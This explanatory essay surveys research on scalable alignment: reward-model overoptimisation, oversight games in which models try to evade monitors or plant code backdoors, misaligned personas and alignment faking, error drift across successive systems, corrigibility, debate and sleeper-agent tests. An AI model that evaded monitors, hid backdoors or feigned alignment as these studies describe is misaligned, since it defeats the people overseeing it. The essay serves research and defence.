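Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with three million to three billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked those answers with the gold model.

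They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

**Best-of-n sampling:** R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

**Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, and falls back to its starting value at d = 5.

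Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they tested it on up to 60,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict how high the gold score would get with a larger one. They compared language models of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. Both reached their peak after almost the same amount of optimisation, so the larger model didn't exploit the proxy sooner.

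Other parts of the experiment were less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size, so extrapolating from that range would have missed the improvement that came with more data. Gao and colleagues also advised caution about extrapolating their formulas, because their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they thought the formulas might fail for models that were.

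#### What followed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning still fitted, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore doesn't depend on having a separate reward model.

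Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their mathematical model, the average improvement in true reward over the original model is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. Developers miss some of the available improvement if K is much smaller than log M, and risk over-optimising if it is much larger.

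Because of the logarithm, collecting more human feedback allows only a little more optimisation. Once data is the limit, doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and one based on log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish between them. If both curves match the data at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, then with a million times more data the √(log M) curve predicts a further gain about 1.6 times the gain across the whole experiment, while the log M curve predicts about 2.2 times.

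Aouad and colleagues prefer √(log M) because it fitted significantly better for the larger proxies and because their theory implies it. The theory gives a reason to expect that curve to continue where we can't choose between curves from the data alone. But it assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. If that assumption fails for the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds, the curve may fail too.

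### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand where optimising a proxy will start to do harm. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. The network can't represent the ideal solution exactly, the data are finite, and training stops before reaching the best possible setting.
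2. The objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can write down everything the developers want.
3. What happens under strong optimisation depends on extreme cases, and in particular on whether the proxy's errors have thicker tails than the true value does.
4. To compare those tails, developers would need a formal description of the true goal, which they don't have.
5. Therefore, they can't locate the breaking point in advance, and should set a limit on how far they optimise.

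The third step relies on theorems for particular families of probability distributions. A distribution has a thick tail if very large values are comparatively common. When the true value has a thicker tail than the proxy's errors, choosing answers with higher proxy scores keeps helping. As the tail of the errors gets thicker, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

Thick tails are hard to notice in small experiments. Suppose one answer in a million contains a flaw that makes the proxy score it far above every good answer. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, there is a 0.1% chance that the sample includes a flawed one. The chosen answer will almost always be good, and will get better as the sample grows from ten answers to 1,000. But a developer who picks the highest-scoring of ten million will almost certainly choose a flawed one.

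Gao and colleagues did predict the curve correctly from a smaller range, but they had a gold model, so they could measure the true score directly at every stage. Developers can do something similar by asking people to judge the answers, as long as people are able to. They may then detect the peak soon after passing it, even if they couldn't predict it. They can also collect new human ratings and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues estimate that doing this k times during reinforcement learning raises the final gold score by β × d × log k, up to some maximum k.

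Maier and colleagues' conclusion is therefore strongest where people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, or where a single failure can't be undone, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's before-and-after argument. They go further than the theorems when they call harmful over-optimisation a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, since not knowing which tail is thicker doesn't make the dangerous case likely. They add that the proxy leaves many aspects of what people want unconstrained, so errors can grow in many directions. This worry is reasonable but isn't based on measurements of any real system.

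The proposed remedy is to stop training early or restrict the size of the model. Either would reduce the risk, but nobody can tell whether a given limit is low enough without knowing where the breaking point is.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

People might judge stronger systems for longer if they had help from AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well such help would work. They had language models play four games between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent, the Houdini, that tries to get past it. They gave each model separate ratings in the two roles, using the Elo system from chess:

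Pr[Guard wins] = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G and E_H are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings in that game. Two players with equal ratings have an even chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points higher wins ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

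"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" fitted lines to the ratings and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the general rating of the Houdini, the model trying to evade oversight, were 400 points above that of the Guard, the model overseeing it.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret enemy among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
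| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor detects hidden functions in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about the same | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% looks much better than the rates for the other games only because a judge can be right half the time by guessing, while random players almost never win the other games. The judge gains very little from the debate.

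The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers. In nested scalable oversight, as Engels and colleagues call it, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard would be 400 points ahead of a Houdini with the same general ability, but the Houdini it ultimately has to oversee has 800 points more general ability. If each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game, oversight succeeds about 9% of the time with one step, 25% with two, 33% with four and 27% with eight. The chance drops at eight steps because the extra opportunities to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

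These numbers are more useful for comparing the games than for forecasting. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, rise for a while, and then level off. They confirmed this pattern in a simple counting game, where models stopped improving once they found the perfect strategy. But for the estimates in the table, they assumed that skill never levels off. A straight line fitted to today's models can't show where either side will stop improving. Oversight of stronger Houdinis would be worse than the line predicts if Guards reached their limit first, and better if Houdinis did.

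The games were also simple. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard. Real attackers could spread a backdoor across several files or hide it in the way two programs interact. The Houdinis were instructed to misbehave, so the estimates concern the ability to evade oversight and don't indicate how often a model would try.

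### Hubinger's argument that the hard cases are still ahead

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger says that well-behaved models don't reassure him because he would expect roughly the same results today whether alignment turned out to be easy or hard.

Good behavior in today's models can be weak evidence about whether alignment is hard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone gives even odds that alignment is hard in the way Hubinger fears. They think today's models would be 90% likely to behave well if alignment were easy and 80% likely if it were hard. After seeing the models behave well, they should lower their probability that alignment is hard only from 50% to 47%.

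One hard problem is overseeing systems that are smarter than people. Like Leike, Hubinger thinks this problem has hardly begun to arise. Some records of a model's work are so long that AI help is useful for reviewing them, but nothing in them is fundamentally beyond human understanding.

The other is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Early in 2024, Hubinger gave three ways in which this could go wrong, with his probability that each would be a catastrophic problem:

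- **Pre-training (5–10%).** A model might become misaligned just from learning to predict enormous amounts of text. He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because much larger models still behave like predictors rather than agents with goals.
- **Misaligned personas (10–15%).** Reinforcement learning might bring out a harmful character that the model learned to imitate during pre-training. This has happened, but so far in an easy form. The models in question tend to write down their bad reasoning, and researchers can provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios.
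- **Long-horizon reinforcement learning (20–25%).** Training a model to achieve results in the world over long periods, as the head of a company does, might produce an agent with goals of its own. Such an agent would benefit from gathering resources and power, and from pretending to be aligned so that training left its goals alone. He thought developers had done too little of this training for the problem to appear.

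Hubinger expects personas to become harder to deal with even if the training method stays the same. A weak model can imitate a rogue AI from a film but is bad at imitating its prediction of what a real superintelligence would do, so reinforcement learning favours the simpler character. As the model improves, imitating a superintelligence starts to earn more reward, and a misaligned version of that character would be much better at hiding its misalignment. A company that had eliminated blackmail and other crude misbehaviour might have learned little about how to detect this more capable character.

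His revised estimate for pre-training shows that measurements can be strong evidence when they test the mechanism in question. Developers made the models much larger, which was the condition he had worried about, and the predicted failure didn't appear. He doesn't give new figures for the other two. On his account, good behaviour from models with little long-horizon training, however many tests they pass, is weak evidence about models that have had a lot of it.

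Hubinger is more hopeful about measuring what happens inside a model. He argues that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but that it isn't clear it can get better at not thinking about the test while doing so. The Gemma 2 results give a small reason not to rely on this, because probes were worse at telling tests from real use in the larger models. Those models may have noticed tests less often, or their awareness of tests may have been harder to detect.

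## Whether errors shrink or accumulate from one system to the next

Even if measurements showed that a present model was aligned well enough, the step-by-step plan would need that alignment to survive every handover to a successor. Nobody expects a perfect handover each time, so the long-run result depends on what happens to small errors. A simple model illustrates this:

next error = r × current error + d

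Here the error measures how far a system is from what its developers intended. Each handover multiplies the error by r and then adds a new error, d. If r is 0.8 and d is 0.01, the error settles at 0.05 wherever it starts, because at that level each handover removes as much error as it adds. If r is 1.1, d is 0.01 and the error starts at 0.01, it reaches about 0.64 after 20 handovers.

The two cases are hard to tell apart after the first few handovers. Three handovers raise a starting error of 0.01 to 0.030 if r is 0.8 and to 0.046 if r is 1.1. Even the favourable case is not enough to satisfy the successor limit. If a steady error of 0.05 gave each system an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe across 1,000 systems would be 63%. For the total risk to stay small, d would also have to shrink.

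### The basin around corrigibility

Christiano argued in 2017 that errors can shrink if the systems are corrigible, meaning roughly that they accept and assist correction. An AI that tries to preserve its own values will pass on any mistakes in them, and its successors may add more, so r in the model is at least 1. A corrigible AI instead wants its successor to share its overseer's preferences. Even if it slightly misunderstands those preferences, it knows that the overseer would want its understanding to become more accurate, so it helps to improve that understanding.

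Systems that start out only roughly corrigible should therefore become more so. Christiano calls the region where this happens a basin of attraction. Developers would only have to get a system into the basin, and wouldn't have to specify human values exactly. He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam.

He also thinks corrigible behaviour is fairly easy to learn. An AI doesn't need a detailed theory of human values to predict that someone who presses the off button wants it to turn off, or that people don't want it to lie to them. Smarter systems should predict this better. But he called the argument "not at all formal" and set aside the possibility that a system which learned corrigibility in training would lose it in unfamiliar situations.

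One objection is that a basin has to be stable in every direction in which a system could change. If a network could change in a million independent ways, and each change had a 99.999% chance of being harmless, the chance that all were harmless would be about one in 22,000. Defenders of the basin argument reply that training moves a network in relatively few directions, so the million chances aren't independent.

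In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that an agent with a particular set of goals is corrigible in a formal game about an off switch. The goals have a strict order of priority, and the goals of deferring to people and keeping the switch usable are separate from the reward for doing the task. This shows that a corrigible agent is possible in the game, but establishing a basin of attraction would also require showing that an agent with slightly wrong goals moves towards the right ones.

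### When the tests have nothing left to find

Jeremy Gillen thinks people have assumed this movement rather than shown it. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Gillen accepts that engineers usually make progress by testing a design and fixing what breaks, and that a corrigible AI would let them do so. But the process stops once the tests reveal nothing more to fix, and Gillen expects this to happen before developers have dealt with the main problems.

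Gillen compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks and drag show up on the lake and are easy to fix. Most of the work is estimating what waves, salt and rust will do, and strengthening parts that have never failed a test. A shipbuilder can calculate the stresses and test each part separately, but AI developers have no comparable theory of what will happen to a system after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims.

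Some flaws might appear only under those conditions. People can spend years following a habit that pleases their parents, then examine it and decide they don't endorse it. An AI might likewise defer to an imagined overseer only on subjects where it thinks the overseer knows more. Such an AI would do well in tests, but would stop deferring once it knew more than the overseer about everything.

Asking the AI for help doesn't remove the difficulty, because the AI would also be guessing about conditions it hadn't met.

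To represent flaws that no test reveals, the error model can track visible and hidden errors separately. Suppose that at each step the visible error, which starts at 0.10, halves, while the hidden error, which starts at 0.01, grows by 30%. After five steps, the visible error has fallen to 0.003, but the hidden error has risen to 0.037. After ten steps, the hidden error is 0.138, which is more than the two errors combined at the start. Developers who measured r only on the visible error would get 0.5 at every step.

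Gillen also considers the reply that each problem found and fixed improves the odds a little. Gillen agrees, but expects the benefit to level off quickly and judges this route "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen reached that judgement by imagining how an AI might work, listing flaws that would pass every available test, and roughly estimating how likely each is, but admits that deliberately searching for flaws could exaggerate the risk. The argument is a good reason not to take the basin for granted, but it doesn't show that hidden errors grow.

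A commenter asked why an AI couldn't notice a problem as it emerged and tell people about it. Gillen thought it could in some cases, but expected most such changes to happen quickly once the AI paid attention to the question. The commenter replied that people often lose their religion in stages and have doubts long before they leave. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy, in which the developers are like a pastor who tries to catch the process early and redirect it. The two sides therefore differ partly on how much warning developers would get, which researchers could study in weaker systems.

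### Irving's two worlds

In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving described the same uncertainty as a question of which of two possible worlds we are in. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem. Capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a defence has to withstand the worst case. Partial solutions are dangerous there because they create a false sense of security.

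In "Basinland", alignment is still hard, but it means searching for good basins. Developers who get a model close enough to one can rely on automated methods and other AIs to bring it the rest of the way. Several partial solutions can add up to a complete one. Irving doesn't consider Basinland safe, and thinks people would still need to monitor their systems and respond to incidents.

Irving doesn't know which world we are in, and thinks the answer may depend on how developers train and deploy AI. We could also be in Basinland without knowing it. In the error model, engineers in Basinland could measure r and try to lower it, but in Adversaria a low measured r would be weak evidence, because the system might be hiding its errors. Irving therefore favours experiments that could help to tell the two worlds apart, and research that would be useful in either, such as work on understanding a network's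 internals.

### Selection with imperfect tests

Errors could also accumulate without any system resisting correction. The Redwood Research blog's Alignment Drift Hypothesis concerns developers who keep selecting models with fixed, unreliable metrics. Selection favours whatever scores well, including flaws that the metrics count as good behaviour. Because the metrics stay the same, selection favours the same flaws in every generation.

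In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) independently simulated a process of this kind. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value to the world and a separate score on an alignment test. Models whose beliefs score better are more likely to be copied into the next generation, while the beliefs' true value has no direct effect on copying. A belief counts as deceptive if it is harmful but scores well.

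In the simplest version, the values and scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

or 25% if the test is unrelated to true value and about 10% if ρ is 0.8. With an unrelated test, selection raised the average share from 25% to about 35%. With a perfect test it fell to zero. Stricter selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed where it settled.

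Another version drew beliefs from three groups: beneficial, neutral and deceptive. The beneficial and deceptive groups had equally good average scores, so the test couldn't distinguish them and mostly eliminated neutral beliefs. When the deceptive group supplied only 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Some of these would have come from the other groups, since an atypical neutral belief can also be harmful and score well.

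Eicher found a significant reduction in deception, without a loss in test scores, only when three changes were combined: evaluators that improved, tests that adapted, and mutations that introduced new beliefs. That suggests that developers who keep improving their tests can reduce deception. The simulation leaves out much of what corrects real products, such as complaints from customers, so it is most relevant to errors that nobody notices outside the test.

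Experiments on real models show that selection isn't the only thing that can shift alignment. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) derived a prediction that the effect of selecting answers by score should depend on how strongly the score is related to misalignment. In most of the experiments the two had little relationship, and training without selection changed alignment at least as much as training with it. The evidence suggested that this change came from how the training answers were produced, which altered the kinds of answers the model saw, so a developer who checked only the selection rule would have missed the cause.

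### What experiments suggest about r

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that errors can grow. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question with an extra remark, while the student sees only the question and learns to predict the same words as the teacher. The updated student then becomes the teacher for the next round.

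Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained two open 14-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful questions, all of which the models had initially refused or answered safely. The extra remark was a harmless phrase, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They then tested the models on 440 other unsafe questions. The table shows the share of those questions that the models complied with when the teacher wrote the training answers.

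| Training | Qwen3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| Harmful questions, with "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| Harmful questions, with friendly comments from a simulated user | up to 64% | not tested |
| Specially selected harmless questions, with "Excellent" | 83% | 70% |

The simulated user had instructions to accept refusals and praised the first ones. When the remark was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same. The problem worsened with model size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

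The result is troubling for anyone who wants to approve a long process after checking one step. Adding "Excellent" to a question did not make the original models more likely to comply, so a test of the remark by itself would have missed the harm, which appeared only after many rounds.

But these rounds are much smaller than the generations in the step-by-step plan. Each is a single training update on one answer, and nobody inspects or repairs the model between updates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also reported the point in training at which the combined misalignment score was highest. Randomly chosen harmless questions caused no misalignment, and they found the harmless questions in the table through a search guided by an already misaligned model. The experiment shows that r can exceed 1 when a model learns from itself without correction, but not what r would be if competent developers inspected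 and repaired the model along the way.

Other studies found a similar decline. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself, and that the decline accumulated over time. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents that stored experience from harmless tasks and consulted it later behaved less safely in high-stakes situations, even though the underlying network never changed. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that began aligned and moved towards unaligned behaviour when rule-breaking was repeatedly rewarded.

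*SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier work, including *Your Agent May Misevolve*, for comparing average safety before and after self-improvement without showing that it caused particular failures. Chance or some other change could explain part of the difference.

Some evidence suggests that errors do not always accumulate. *SAHOO* (2026) describes a system that improves its own answers while enforcing fixed constraints and monitoring how far the answers drift in meaning, wording and structure. The paper reports better quality and stable alignment on three kinds of task, but leaves open whether the drift detector would work against a system that was trying to evade it. The audit results Leike cites also improved from one Claude model to the next, though people corrected the models throughout. In the automated-researcher study, a weaker model improved a stronger one, but the study covers only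 one step.

None of this work measures r over a long line of systems in which each aligned the next. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether safety requirements persist when AI systems repeatedly revise the process that improves them. Such a revision might relax the rules for accepting later changes, so a guarantee for one version of the process has to be checked again for the next. In the error model, r would then change from step to step.

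### Why a system can't simply vouch for its successor

A mathematical proof that each successor is safe would remove the need to estimate r. Researchers working on this problem call a property "tiling" if each agent in a sequence passes it on to the next, the way a tile pattern repeats across a floor.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule, also using T. It can't check every future action in advance, because a successor whose choices it could already work out would be of little use. Instead, it has to argue in general that the successor's actions will be safe, because the successor will act only on proofs and whatever T proves is true.

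T can't supply the second part of that argument. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 applies to any consistent or inconsistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic:

**Löb's theorem.** If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) draws the consequence that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already knows the answer. The proof is short:

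1. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ is true". Logic allows sentences that refer to their own provability in this way.
3. If T proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, and the two together would give a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning itself.
4. By the assumption in step 1, a proof of φ would make φ true. T has therefore shown that if it proves L, φ is true, which is exactly what L means.
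5. So T has proved L. It can now prove that it has proved L, and φ follows.

Since φ can be any statement, a system that trusted all its own proofs could prove that 1 equals 2, or that a disastrous action is safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying AI in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation has to reason with a weaker system than the one before. An agent that starts ten levels up runs out of levels after ten generations. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers letting the second agent help to prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean forbidding changes to parts of its code. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the theorem by weakening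 what it means for an agent to believe something. Its agents trust particular beliefs for which they have strong evidence, but have no general confidence in their own beliefs.

### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) gives a simple way around the obstacle in a toy problem. A program receives either an offer of chocolate or the code of another program, which it can accept or reject as its successor. The program should take the chocolate, and so should every later program in any chain of successors.

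The obvious design accepts a successor only after finding a proof in T that the successor is good. A program is good if every program in every chain starting from it takes the chocolate. To prove that this design is good, T would have to prove that any program it proves good really is good. T can prove that a program that refuses chocolate isn't good, so T would also have to prove that it never proves such a program good. If T were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that this program is good, so T would in effect have to prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

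Payor therefore redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. The new design accepts a successor only if it finds such a proof. It is easy to prove in T that this design is good, because it takes the chocolate and its rule for accepting successors meets the definition. The program can then accept a copy of itself without assuming that everything T proves is true.

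T still can't prove that every program in the chain will take the chocolate. A person who trusts T can conclude this by following the chain. The first program has a proof about the second, so the second takes the chocolate and has a proof about the third, and so on. This argument assumes that T's proofs are sound, which T can't prove about itself. Payor's program has a small formal version of what the user who proposed the term "asymptotic alignment" expected of an aligned model, since it can establish that each successor it accepts will come with a proof.

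Payor calls the method brittle and credits the idea to a suggestion made 13 years earlier. The program rejects a successor that looks only for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because accepting it would again require trust in T. The example also depends on a property that is easy to define. If "takes the chocolate" were a slightly wrong definition of safety, every successor could satisfy it perfectly and still have the original error. In the error model, d would be 0 and r would be 1. Christiano's basin is supposed to correct the original error as well.

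One commenter suggested accepting a small risk at each step, provided the risks fall fast enough. If the first handover has a 1% chance of failing and each later one is half as likely to fail as the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however long the chain is. Payor replied that realistic cases may well need probabilities, but that someone would have to explain why we should trust those probabilities on questions of safety.

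Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, which may make such results easier to prove. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs for agents that choose whatever action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing their situation. If such an agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. But this agent makes no later decisions that it would have to trust.

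A more realistic agent decides each action separately. To prove the same result for it, Demski and colleagues assume that it can estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also allow each self-modification to change only one decision. They expect that researchers can relax this restriction considerably, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

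## Which experiments bear on a claim about the limit

No experiment can cover every level of capability, so a result on current models supports an asymptotic claim only through an argument that connects the two. UK AISI suggests writing that argument out as a safety case and then testing its assumptions, since researchers may be able to test some of them without a superhuman system.

For instance, the argument for debate assumes that people judge small claims correctly and that training finds the best strategies. People's ability to judge a given claim doesn't depend on how capable the debaters are, so a result from 2026 should still hold for later systems if their debates end in similar claims. The success of training may well depend on capability, because a stronger model could be better at resisting it. If so, success with one model is weak evidence about more capable ones, and researchers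 need to see how the result changes as models improve. Both kinds of test bear more directly on the limit than measuring how often a current model misbehaves.

### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, people who aren't experts in a subject answer questions about it with help from an AI. Researchers compare their answers with those of experts, and with the answers non-experts give unaided:

share of gap closed = (assisted score − unaided score) / (expert score − unaided score)

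If non-experts score 50% unaided and 80% with the method, and experts score 90%, the method has closed 75% of the gap between them. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues studied it in 2022 using question answering.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar test with a weaker AI model in place of the non-expert. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of a set of abstract logic puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash only 12.5%. The stronger model proposed answers and critiqued them, and the weaker model judged which were right. With the help of the critiques, the weaker model's judging score came within three percentage points of the stronger model's.

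This shows that a weak judge can make good use of a stronger model that isn't trying to deceive it, but not that the judge could catch one that was. To learn something about the limit, researchers would have to vary the size of the gap, for example by giving the same AI to laypeople, students and near-experts. If laypeople and students both closed 70% of their gap, the method might keep working as the gap widened, but if students closed 70% and laypeople only 20%, it probably wouldn't. Someone also has to know the right answers, so a test that relies on human experts can't go beyond the best human knowledge.

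### Debates before a weaker judge

In Barnes's debates between people, the dishonest side could win by steering the argument towards points so confusing that nobody could find the mistake. A single adviser can do something similar. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues that compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

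In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage the questions were about. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit on tasks where a weaker judge could see all the relevant information. Debaters may therefore have helped partly by quoting text the judge lacked. Some of these studies also assigned the adviser in consultancy a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would if the adviser chose its own answer.

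Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages. Their judges saw the whole problem, the proposer chose its own answer, and the critic could agree with it. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 90% of answers are right, a judge who accepts every answer has 90% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 47%.

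The table compares debate with consultancy. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer for themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
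| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance, and the gain for the largest Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, neither condition held. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from general ability.

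These results are limited evidence about the debate theorems. The first critique produced the entire gain, and verdicts with and without later rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time, so the study hardly tests the many rounds on which the recursive theorems rely. The models were also not trained to win debates, so they had little chance to learn the confusing tactics that Barnes's human debaters discovered.

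### Stability and obfuscation in practice

Debate theorems also require arguments that hold up despite small errors. Similarly, the version with cross-examination in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* covers only computations whose result changes by at most K times any small change in the judge's answers. Whether real arguments have this property depends on the arguments, not the model, so researchers can study it now. UK AISI proposes making small changes to the answers inside debates with human and AI participants and seeing how the result changes.

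A proper test needs an opponent who chooses which answers to change, because random changes would give a misleadingly good result. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, the debate concludes that most studies do, and each study's answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. Independent errors will almost never change the 17 supporting answers needed to reverse the conclusion, but errors that come in groups of exactly 17 can reverse it in up to 3.9% of cases (66 × 1% / 17).

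AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one fragile step. For example, a debater may start by restating the question, and an error there ruins everything that follows. AISI also expects accidental mistakes to do less harm than deliberate ones. If so, a weaker form of stability might be enough. Experimenters could check this by comparing the harm done by mistakes people make naturally with the harm done by mistakes an opponent picks.

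Obfuscated arguments need a separate test, because it isn't clear how often AI debaters will find them. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a dataset of questions on which a dishonest system could win with an obfuscated argument. Some could be based on the false claim that a product of two huge primes is itself prime, since the experimenters would know the factors and the debaters couldn't find them. Researchers could then train debaters under both the old and new rules. If dishonest debaters won only under the old rules, that would support the theorem. If debaters didn't produce obfuscated arguments under either set of rules, the models might be too weak to invent them, and the experiment would have to be repeated with stronger models.

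### Flaws that a red team plants

UK AISI also proposes a way to test alignment methods on models that are known to be misaligned:

1. A red team gives a model a misaligned goal, using whatever training data and methods it likes within a limit on computing power.
2. A second team applies the alignment method without knowing what the red team did.
3. The researchers measure how much of the planted behaviour remains.

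The second team must not know what the flaw is, because it could then train directly against that flaw, which developers can't do when they don't know what is wrong with a model.

Earlier studies planted flaws this way, but the testers knew about them. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only when they saw a trigger, and reinforcement learning without the trigger largely failed to remove the behaviour. In the same year, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to hide its abilities unless given a password, and reinforcement learning largely recovered them. Højmark and colleagues also knew which authority they had trained each test model to please.

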